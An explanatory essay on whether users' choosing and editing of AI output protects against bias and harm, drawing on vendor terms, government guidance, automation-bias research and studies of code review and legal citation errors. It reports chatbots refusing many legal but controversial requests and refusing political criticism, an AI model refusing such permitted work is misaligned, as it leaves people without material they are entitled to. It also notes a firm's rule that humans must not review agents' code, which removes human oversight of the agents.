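# User choice and editing as a safeguard against bias and harm in AI-generated output

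## The claim that users can correct AI output

Some of the text, images, code and other material that generative AI systems produce is false, biased or dangerous. Companies that sell these systems often respond that the output is only a suggestion, which the user can accept, reject or change. On this view, user review (inspecting an output before relying on it) protects people against faults, which are features that would cause harm if someone used the output unchanged.

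GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, is a typical case. When a programmer starts typing a function, Copilot proposes a continuation, shown in a different style from the existing code. The programmer can accept all or part of it, dismiss it, or keep typing. If the proposed function checks passwords and has a security hole, the programmer can protect the program's users by discarding the suggestion or rewriting the bad line, but only if they notice the hole. Otherwise, they may accept the code with one keystroke and put the hole into the program.

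### What makers and employers tell users

GitHub has said from early on that users can correct Copilot's output. Its 2022 product page, *Your AI pair programmer*, invited programmers to cycle through suggestions and "decide which to accept, reject, or edit". "As the developer, you are always in charge," the page added, and it compared Copilot to a compiler or a pen. GitHub also reported that users accepted 26% of the completions they saw. Users therefore often turn suggestions down, but the acceptance rate does not show whether they turn down the faulty ones, because dismissing a suggestion as irrelevant lowers the rate just as much as rejecting it for a bug.

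Microsoft (2023) made the same promise when it introduced Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel and its other office programs: "You decide what to keep, modify or discard." It expected some of Copilot's drafts to be "usefully wrong". Microsoft's training material still makes the promise in almost the same words. The company has also argued, in a passage quoted in the trade publication UC Today, that an AI's answer "isn't the final word" and that people have to make something from it.

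More recent documents keep the user's freedom to choose and attach duties to it. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions states that "No code changes occur without deliberate user action" and that "Users assume all risks associated with generated code". GitHub's April 2026 terms of service make the user responsible for "reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use". An older set of terms, which the monitoring service ConductAtlas preserves in *User Responsibility for Suggestions*, already left users with all responsibility for their code and added that "It is entirely your decision whether to use Suggestions". According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, those older terms now cover only business licences bought before 5 March 2026. Whatever their legal effect, such clauses allocate risk between a company and its customer and are not evidence that review works.

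Microsoft's messages about Copilot are not entirely consistent. In July 2026, the company published a one-page guide to validating Copilot's output before acting on it (Microsoft, 2026). A few months earlier, Law (2026), in *If Copilot Is ‘For Entertainment Only,’ What Does That Mean for Work?*, had pointed out that the consumer version's terms described Copilot as for entertainment purposes only, while Microsoft was marketing it as a serious workplace assistant.

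Public employers have turned the claim into an instruction to their staff. In *How to review generative AI outputs*, the provincial government of British Columbia tells its staff "You are the decision-maker" and expects them to be alert to bias. It gives them questions to ask about each output, including whether it portrays some identities more positively than others, leaves out an important group, or treats certain perspectives as normal. It says staff should not use an output they feel is biased. In its *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, Canada's federal government likewise asks employees to check for stereotypes and to learn about bias so that they get better at spotting it.

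Judges in England and Wales receive similar advice. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) states that AI-generated information will "inevitably" reflect errors and biases in its training data, that judges must bear in mind "the need to correct this", and that they are personally responsible for material produced in their name. The European Commission's *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) go further. Rule 2 requires staff to assess every response for bias and factual error, and Rule 4 forbids them to copy output directly into public documents.

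### Bias, harm and over-reliance

Bias in this setting usually means a systematic tilt for or against a group of people or a point of view. An assistant that makes nearly every engineer in its stories a man is biased in this sense. (GitHub also uses the word for something milder, Copilot's leaning towards certain programming languages and coding styles.)

Researchers commonly distinguish two harms that such a tilt can cause. Representational harm occurs when a system shows some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them or leaves them out. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) takes this definition from Blodgett and traces the idea to work by Barocas and colleagues and by Crawford in 2017. An image generator causes this harm if it draws only men when asked for a chief executive. Allocative harm occurs when a person or group is unfairly denied something,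 such as a job or a loan. Women suffer this harm if they are denied interviews because a recruiter used AI summaries that undersold them.

The same bias can cause both representational and allocative harm. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) discusses how systems that associate leadership and technical skill with men reinforce a stereotype and contribute to unfair hiring. They also narrow the futures that people can picture for themselves, which the paper counts as a further harm. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, follows Shelby and colleagues in also listing worse service for some groups, harm between individuals such as stalking, and harm to society at large. No list of harms is generally accepted, according to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), and work on generative AI often classes every harm except allocative harm as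 representational.

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to favour an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. A benefits officer shows this bias by using the income figure in an AI summary despite having the client's payslip on the desk with a different figure. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong or harmful AI output when checking or ignoring it would have led to a better result. GitHub gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect output. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but haste or ignorance of the subject can also cause it.

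The mistakes take two forms. An error of commission is following a system's wrong advice, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's wrong replacement for a correct word. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer overlooks a misspelling the spell-checker did not mark.

### The argument and its premises

Neither GitHub nor Microsoft sets out the reasoning in full, but it needs four premises to work:

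- The output has no effect until a user adopts it.
- The user can see what is wrong with it.
- The user wants to put it right.
- The user can do so.

The user will stop a fault if all four conditions hold for it, but the fault can get through if any one of them fails.

Whether AI output has any effect before a user adopts it depends mostly on the product's design. GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions leave the file unchanged until the programmer accepts them, though a suggestion can still influence a programmer who reads and rejects it. AI agents act on a user's behalf and may finish an action before anyone has looked at it. GitHub urges caution with agents in sensitive domains where their actions are irreversible or highly consequential.

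AI makers are most cautious in their own documents about whether users can spot errors. GitHub says people over-rely on AI mainly because mistakes in its output "may be hard to detect". British Columbia warns staff that false output can sound convincing and that bias can be subtle. The English judges' guidance describes AI as a poor way to find new information that one cannot verify, and adds that people who represent themselves in court rarely have the skills to verify what a chatbot tells them about the law. A user may therefore be a good safeguard in a familiar subject but a very weak one outside it. The Government of Canada says staff should consider whether they could identify inaccurate content before they start, and should not use content whose quality they cannot confirm.

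Copilot users usually have a motive to correct its output, since a programmer whose code fails has to fix it. This makes the motive easy to take for granted. But a landlord who asks for a letter rejecting a tenant may see nothing wrong with a prejudiced draft, and someone who wants defamatory text has no reason to remove the defamation. Letting such users edit the output does not protect anyone, and they may make it worse.

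Users who notice a problem in AI output may still be unable to correct it, because writing a better paragraph takes more knowledge and time than rejecting one. For example, a reader considering British Columbia's question about missing groups may sense that a summary of public opinion leaves someone out but not know what those people would have said. The province advises such readers to consult subject matter experts, so correcting the summary depends on whether any are available.

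People draw either a strong or a weak conclusion from these premises. The strong conclusion is that user review is enough, so a developer who lets users choose and edit output needs to do little else about bias or harm. The weak conclusion is that user review reduces harm when combined with other safeguards, such as filters and testing before release.

The companies' practice fits the weak claim. On the same 2023 page where it told users that they decide, Microsoft also listed filters for harmful content, blocks on sensitive topics and tools to detect and correct bias in data. In its design guidelines for AI products, Microsoft asks designers to make it easy to edit or recover when the system is wrong, and separately to keep the system from reinforcing unfair stereotypes. GitHub filters suggestions before anyone sees them. Under Canada's federal guide, users should review output, and institutions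 that deploy a tool should test its data, model and outputs for bias both before deployment and afterwards. The strong claim is mostly implied, in advertising that mentions only the user's control and in terms of use that leave the user with all the risk.

The two versions need very different evidence. A single common kind of harm that users cannot stop is enough to refute the strong claim. The weak claim can be true however many faults users miss, as long as review stops some and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. But it could still be false if adding review leaves people no safer, either because developers test less when they count on users to catch faults, or because users check less when they assume the developer has already filtered the output.

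### The case for leaving the decision to users

Users know things about their task that no developer can know, which is a reason to give them control even if companies also want to shift blame. The Government of British Columbia reminds its staff that AI tools cannot understand people's lived experience, values or cultural context, and cannot fully understand a particular job without clear direction. A slur is a fault in a press release but may belong in a novel, or in a history of segregation that quotes its sources. The writer knows what kind of document it is, while a filter that checks only the words will get at least one of these cases wrong.

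People also disagree about what counts as biased. *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output*, by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, describes how Google's Gemini chatbot in early 2024 generated images of people of colour in historical settings where the people had been white. Some commentators complained that AI had gone "woke", while others saw a faulty attempt to fight bias. If the second group was right, Google's correction caused the problem and affected every user who made that sort of request, whereas a user's bad edit affects only one document. Spreading the decision over many people therefore limits the effect of each mistake, although this advantage shrinks if most of them make the same one.

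Jacob Mchangama, who directs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, has defended user control at the greatest length. In *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article for the American free-speech foundation FIRE, he contrasts "User Empowerment" with "Preemptive Safetyism". User empowerment treats generative AI as a neutral tool and attributes harm to how people use it, so the law should punish fraud and harassment but leave controversial topics alone. Preemptive safetyism blocks speech before anyone creates it. In 2024 his organisation gave six major chatbots 268 prompts on controversial but legal subjects, and they refused more than 40% of them. When it repeated the tests in 2025, they refused about 25%. By his own account, most people would not mind the refusals. In each of the 33 countries his organisation surveyed, fewer than half of respondents supported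 letting AI generate content that might, for instance, offend religious beliefs. He answers that democracies must protect some freedoms against majorities.

His colleague Jordi Calvet-Bademunt worries about the effect on readers, and said in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025) that heavy restriction harms "the diversity of perspective I can obtain". In a joint article, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt propose that chatbots let users customise them more and avoid flat refusals, because refusals can drive people towards chatbots that specialise in hateful content. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used similar language in October 2025 to defend his company's decision to allow erotica for adults. He wrote that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) and would try to help users reach their long-term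 goals "without being paternalistic" (quoted in Futurism).

There is evidence that limits set by companies can also cause harm. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, asked ten commercial language models for material critical of governments and leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was repressive. Users cannot edit a text that the model refused to write. Complaining is not easy either. *Moderation at the Crossroads*, from the UChicago Data Science Institute, describes a review of the policies of 14 popular generative AI tools, which found that few explained how users could appeal a moderation decision.

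A suggestion is also easier to contest than an automatic decision. Someone who dislikes a draft can delete it without giving reasons or waiting for an appeal, whereas someone denied a benefit by an automated system must first find out why. Canadian federal policy makes a similar distinction. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making doesn't cover brainstorming or drafting routine correspondence, but it does apply when an AI system makes or informs an administrative decision. The Government of Canada gives the example of summarizing a client's data, because a summary can affect how an officer views the case. The officer can easily change or delete that summary, but the client may never see it.

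All of these defenders allow exceptions to the strong claim. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt accept refusals on solid public-interest grounds, such as preventing child sexual abuse material. Altman said that OpenAI would still not allow "things that cause harm to others" and would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently. Their arguments are also more about who has the right to judge an output than about how well that person judges it. Someone can agree that a novelist, not OpenAI, should decide what goes into the novel and still doubt that a hurried recruiter will notice a slanted summary. Experiments can test whether users notice faults and fix them.

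### What would count as adequate

Whether user review protects people "adequately" depends on the comparison, and at least three standards are in use or implied.

The lowest is that review should do better than no review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers use AI to draft 1,000 job advertisements and that 200 of the drafts contain wording that puts women off. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer identifies as faulty. If it is 60%, and the employers repair every fault they identify, 80 bad advertisements remain. This remainder is the residual harm, and it is well below 200. In general, with N outputs of which a share f is faulty, a catch rate c, and a share r of the identified faults that users actually repair, the number left over is

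N × f × (1 − c × r).

Almost any review passes this test, because c and r only need to be above zero. The test suits someone who will use AI anyway and is deciding whether to check its output.

A stricter standard is that reviewed output be as safe as work done without AI. GitHub came close to this standard in 2022 when it told programmers to test and vet Copilot's code as they would any code containing material they "did not independently originate". Suppose the same employers would have written 100 bad advertisements without AI. Review that leaves 80 meets the standard. But if a quarter of the faults that employers identify survive their edits, r falls to 0.75, 110 bad advertisements remain, and AI with review is worse than no AI. The comparison requires a figure for unaided work, which nobody may have collected. It also depends on volume, because employers who publish twice as many advertisements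 when drafting becomes easy can do twice the harm at the same error rate.

The third standard sets a level of harm that the system must stay below, regardless of how well people did the work before. Canada's federal guide uses this kind of language when it refers to lowering information-security risks to "an acceptable level", and it tells institutions not to deploy a tool if they cannot manage the risk of biased output. Somebody has to choose the level, and *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* argues that whoever designs a measurement must justify the threshold at which a harm becomes serious enough to matter in its context. The right threshold for an email inviting colleagues to a team-building event, which the Canadian guide lists as a low-risk use, would be far too lax for a summary of a client's file.

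## The steps of a correction, and how often users check

Judging user review by any of these standards requires an estimate of how many faults it stops. Stopping a fault takes four steps: the user checks the output, notices the fault, decides to act on it, and fixes it.

Suppose a charity worker asks a chatbot to draft a letter telling a tenant how to appeal against an eviction, and the draft gives the wrong deadline. The tenant will still get a wrong deadline if the worker fails at any step of the correction. The worker may send the letter unread, or read it for tone and pass over the date because nothing marks it as wrong. They may doubt the date but leave it because the post is about to go. Or they may look up the rule, misread it and put in a different wrong date.

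Let h be the share of outputs that are faulty when they reach the user. Let c be the chance that the user checks a faulty output, d the chance that they notice the fault if they check, a the chance that they decide to act if they notice, and r the chance that they repair the fault if they act. The share of outputs still faulty after review is then

h × (1 − c × d × a × r).

This splits each of the two rates in the earlier formula for residual harm into two factors. Now c stands only for checking, the catch rate is c × d, and the chance that a user repairs a fault they have identified is a × r.

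Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, with c = 0.5, d = 0.4, a = 0.9 and r = 0.9. Users check 25 of the faulty drafts, notice the fault in 10, act on 9 and repair about 8, so about 42 get through. Users repair most of the faults they notice, but review stops only about 16% of all faults because 40 of the 50 go unchecked or unnoticed.

The formula leaves out faults that users introduce. If the same users spoiled 1% of the 950 sound drafts by "correcting" something that was right, they would create 9 or 10 new faults and cancel the benefit of their other corrections. The rarer faults are, the more these mistakes matter, since there are more sound drafts to spoil and fewer faulty ones to fix.

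Checking and noticing are also less distinct in practice than in the formula. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a "silent defect" that passed the automated checks. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. People can therefore say truthfully that they checked when they did nothing that would have revealed the fault, so we can conclude little from a high c unless we also know d.

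A correction can fail even after someone else has pointed out the error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on legal AI errors, describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents told the court that his side's brief contained invented quotations and invented legal claims. The next day the lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with AI and hadn't verified the citations, and he filed a corrected version. According to Brinsa, the lawyer had removed the quotation marks but left in the false descriptions of the cases.

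### Fewer faults or more checking

A developer can lower h by improving the model, and an employer can try to raise c by telling staff to check more. In the example, halving h leaves 25 faulty drafts, and about 21 of them get through. Doubling c, so that users check every faulty draft, still lets 34 through. To reach 21 by review alone, users would have to check every faulty draft and also notice 72% of the faults instead of 40%.

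Halving h removes half of the faults that now get through, while doubling c adds as many repairs as users already make. Doubling c is therefore better only if users already repair more than a third of all faults.

This comparison treats c and d as fixed, but both may fall as faults become rarer. That would usually cancel only part of the gain from a better model, but it could cancel the whole gain where review had been working well. For example, reviewers who repair 60% of 50 faults leave 20. If a better model makes only 25 faults and the reviewers stop checking in response, all 25 remain.

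The best evidence that d might fall comes from psychology experiments in which people search images for a target. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and has proved hard to reduce. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it in people who label data for AI systems. When one item in ten was a target, individuals missed 51.1% of the targets on average. Pooling the judgements of more labellers reduced errors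 in most conditions, but it did not reduce misses in this one because individuals already missed more than half the targets.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute the effect mainly to people demanding more evidence before they report a target. When targets are rare, people can still tell them from non-targets about as well, but they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on attention. They tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time.

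It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI output. Participants in search experiments know what they are looking for, but readers of an AI draft may not know what kind of fault to look for. The effect also depends on feedback. In several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues review, it appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks did the opposite and applied the label more freely as true examples became rare. If this holds for AI users, the danger is greatest where they get frequent confirmation that the output was fine, as programmers do when accepted code runs. People who read AI summaries of reports they never open get little feedback.

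The evidence that c falls is more direct but comes from fewer people. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that a citation to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it". The interviews don't establish whether users stay alert after such a failure.

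### When checking pays

Checking less as a model improves can be reasonable. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a fault, multiplied by the loss it would cause the user, exceeds the effort of checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a financial brief that takes 27 minutes to check in full and in which an uncaught error loses 10 hours. Since 27 minutes is 4.5% of 10 hours, checking every such brief takes more time than it saves if fewer than 4.5% of them contain an error.

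This calculation assumes that a check always leads to a repair. With the rates in the earlier illustration, a check leads to a repair only 32% of the time, which raises the threshold to about 14%. People who are bad at spotting faults therefore have less reason to look for them. The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. If the person checking the brief bears only a tenth of the 10-hour loss and a client bears the rest, checking is worthwhile for that person only when at least 45% of briefs are wrong, although the client would want a check at 4.5%.

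Lijo also asks how long a user should keep looking. Suppose that a fault, if there is one, takes κ minutes to find on average, and that each further minute of looking has the same chance of finding it. After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains a fault the user has not found is h × e^(−V/κ). Finding the fault saves the loss L minus the cost of repair R. The user should stop once another minute of looking is expected to save less than a minute, which happens when the chance of an unfound fault has dropped to

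κ / (L − R).

With κ = 5 minutes, L = 600 and R = 10, the stopping point is 0.85%. A user whose model makes errors in 10% of drafts should check each one for about 12 minutes, while a user whose model makes errors in 1% should check for less than one minute. Both end up with errors in 0.85% of finished drafts. So under these assumptions, halving h from 10% to 5% saves the user time but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work. Quality improves only when h falls below 0.85%, at which point a rational user stops checking. Lijo found that the final error rates were no longer exactly equal under other assumed patterns of search.

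Users also have to know h, and they rarely do. In Lijo's model, someone who believes errors are ten times rarer than they really are can save about 12 minutes of work per draft but lose 33 minutes overall after dealing with the extra errors. Someone who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 4.5% of a model's drafts are wrong, a user would need to check about 67 drafts in a row thoroughly without finding an error. After ten clean drafts, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

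Lijo tested parts of the theory on AI reviewers, not on people. A Claude model checked AI-written financial briefs, some with one planted wrong figure, and its instructions set out the costs given above. When it was told truthfully that 2% of the briefs were wrong, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. When the stated rate was truthful and 10% or higher, it checked every line. When Lijo told it that 3% were wrong but the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This supports the claim that a false belief about reliability can make a competent reviewer miss errors, but people may not follow the arithmetic as closely. The regular users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed weighed similar things roughly, saying they checked more when the stakes were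 high and less when they were rushed or trusted the system.

### What people say and do in everyday use

Most Americans who use AI say they check its output. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a study by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. They asked an open question about whether, why and how people checked results from generative AI. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did.

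The 75% figure is a share of people, so it is not an estimate of c. Someone who checks one answer in twenty counts as checking "sometimes". The figure is also self-reported, and respondents may feel they ought to check. Only 25% of them mentioned comparing the output with another source, such as a search engine or a website, though others may have done so without mentioning it. This kind of check is the most likely to expose a plausible false statement.

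About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This takes little effort and works well for absurd errors, but it makes c depend on how the fault looks, so a convincing falsehood will not be checked. Kelley and colleagues point out the same danger.

The reasons people gave for not checking fit the cost-benefit rule fairly well. Some used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant things. Some had checked at first and then come to trust it. Others felt that checking defeated the purpose: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Being unaware of AI's mistakes was not the main obstacle, since 70% of the full sample said that generative AI makes them at least sometimes.

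Records of actual conversations avoid the problem of self-report but show only part of what users do. Anthropic (2026) based its AI Fluency Index on 9,830 conversations with its Claude chatbot during one week in January 2026. An AI classifier marked whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours, such as checking facts. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier replies to refine the work. Refinement does not always involve careful review, because asking for a shorter version also counts. Anthropic had also selected only conversations with several exchanges, which excludes people who left after one answer.

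Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in the 8,424 conversations with refinement as in the others. This may be because difficult tasks prompt both refinement and questioning.

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, meaning a finished product such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the result. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning.

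Anthropic suggests that polished work may seem to need no further questions. It also offers less worrying explanations: facts may matter less in these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and users may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Those checks would not appear in the conversation, and neither would a user's silent comparison of an answer with what they already know. The index is therefore better evidence of what people ask of Claude than of how much they check.

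### When a correction takes extra work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether people correct less when correcting takes more effort. The researchers paid 2,784 online workers to review greenhouse gas emissions figures described as an AI's readings of tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables, each with one figure, and judged whether the figure was right. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

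Workers who had to supply the right figure marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more errors. It is unclear from their answers whether they looked less hard or noticed errors and left them to avoid the extra work, so the loss could be in d or in a. But they also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared after adjusting for the workers' characteristics. The extra work therefore made people more inclined to leave figures alone, but not worse at the task overall. This inclination is harmful if a missed error does much more damage than a needless change.

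Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but it had no clear effect. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best. In any case, effort could not make up for missing knowledge. Workers corrected 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

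Their attitudes toward AI mattered more. Those who had viewed it more negatively in a survey a week earlier accepted fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false alarms.

One result suggests that a run of good output doesn't quickly make people careless. Some workers saw three correct figures first and others saw three wrong ones, but there was no meaningful difference in how they handled the remaining seven. However, three figures may be too few to build trust, and the task was short.

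### Invented citations in court

People keep citing AI-invented cases in court filings, even though user review should work well for legal citations. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a case exists, and filing an invented one can bring a penalty and public embarrassment. In the first well-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

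Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. He had identified 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people who represent themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Checking is harder for these people than for a lawyer.

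The count shows that faults get past users, but not how often. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It omits fake citations that users removed before filing and those that nobody in court noticed. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI and checked properly. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

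New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits this largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline has come mostly from a lower h, and users may be checking no more than before.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

Even willing reviewers run out of time, and software companies have the best records of what happens when they do. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can inspect before they become part of the product. The colleague provides a second check, after the programmer who used the AI.

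He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not reach the target until the tenth month. By then, its total volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times the level of early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

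The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Because the total number of pull requests grew so much, these figures imply that people were reviewing more than twice as many as before, and that the number with no human review had grown roughly ninefold. Automated AI reviewers made up for much of the drop in human review, as the share they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

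The programmers' colleagues do not seem to have given AI-written code less attention than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the rest to get a human review, and received slightly more comments. The volume of code explains the decline better than misplaced trust in AI does.

It is less clear whether the decline did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures would miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with generous AI budgets and many new projects.

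Review is under similar strain in open-source projects, mainly among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that stayed steady from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. For pull requests from people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

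*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports developers' accounts that the growing volume of code can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Many used AI to help them review and said it improved quality and speed, but they reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. At least one company, the software firm StrongDM, has given up human code review on principle. Its instructions to its AI agents state that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", which sets c to zero for human reviewers and leaves automated checks to find the faults.

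## How well people catch mistakes in AI output

Users who check an output can still miss what is wrong with it. Psychologists studied this problem long before generative AI existed, mostly in people who worked with automated equipment.

### Automation bias before generative AI

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied how people used automated aids in simulated cockpits. They separated errors of commission, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, from errors of omission, such as overlooking a failing engine because no warning came on. Doctors and nurses can make the same kinds of mistakes with software that suggests diagnoses or prescriptions, and Goddard and colleagues published a review of this automation bias in 2012.

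Researchers have proposed several causes. Following an aid takes less effort than working out the answer. People may also see the aid as an authority that knows more than they do, and check it less as their trust grows. An aid also affects where people look. For example, a doctor whose software highlights one blood result may spend less time on another that matters more.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If people are saving effort, rewarding accuracy should help them catch more mistakes. If they are deferring to an authority, their beliefs about who made a mistake should affect whether they correct it. If the aid directs their attention, even motivated people should miss problems it does not flag.

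How well people catch mistakes seems to depend partly on effort. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people followed fewer wrong recommendations when they were accountable for their accuracy. But it is unclear how far the older findings apply to generative AI. Chatbots write fluent answers to almost any question, while Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that much of the earlier research used tools with very simple output, such as a verdict on whether a product was defective.

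### When the AI is almost always wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from a language model. The researchers chose questions the model nearly always got wrong, because following good advice is often sensible and would not count as over-reliance.

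In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Access to AI also made people more confident and less accurate. In the second experiment, unpaid participants' average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. This is unusual, because people generally give too little weight to advice from others, moving only about a third of the way towards it.

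In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third experiment, they saw a reminder of these terms before every question. Paid participants without AI declined 41% of the questions, got 27% right and got 32% wrong. Those with AI declined 8%, got 16% right and got 76% wrong. At those rates, participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question and would have done better by declining all six questions.

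The payments helped a little. Paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions and got 16% right, while unpaid participants consulted it on 5.3 and got 11% right. Saving effort is therefore probably part of the explanation, but much of the effect remained even when careless answers cost money. Larger sums might have reduced it further. In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results, and people again almost stopped declining.

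The conditions were unusual because few people know or care about the colour of a cartoon turtle, and participants had no reason to expect the AI to be so bad at these questions. Some newer models got many of them right. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people also stop declining to answer when the advice is usually correct. Still, the results are a problem for rules such as the Canadian government's, which tells staff not to use content whose quality they cannot confirm. Staff can only follow that rule if they recognise that they do not know the answer, and a confident wrong answer made people less likely to admit that they did not know.

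### How an average can hide missed errors

Most AI tools are right much of the time, which makes missed errors harder to see in the results. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. The questions resembled the work of overseeing AI systems, such as checking facts, spotting dangerous plans and detecting whether a model was lying. At least three raters answered each question without help, and at least three answered it with each of two kinds of AI help. The researchers used the most common answer as the group's answer.

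One kind of help was a shortlist of up to three answers from Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. Raters saw the answers in random order, with a short reason for each. The groups' overall accuracy was about the same with the shortlist (61.7%) as without help (62.5%), while Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. But on the questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the shortlist.

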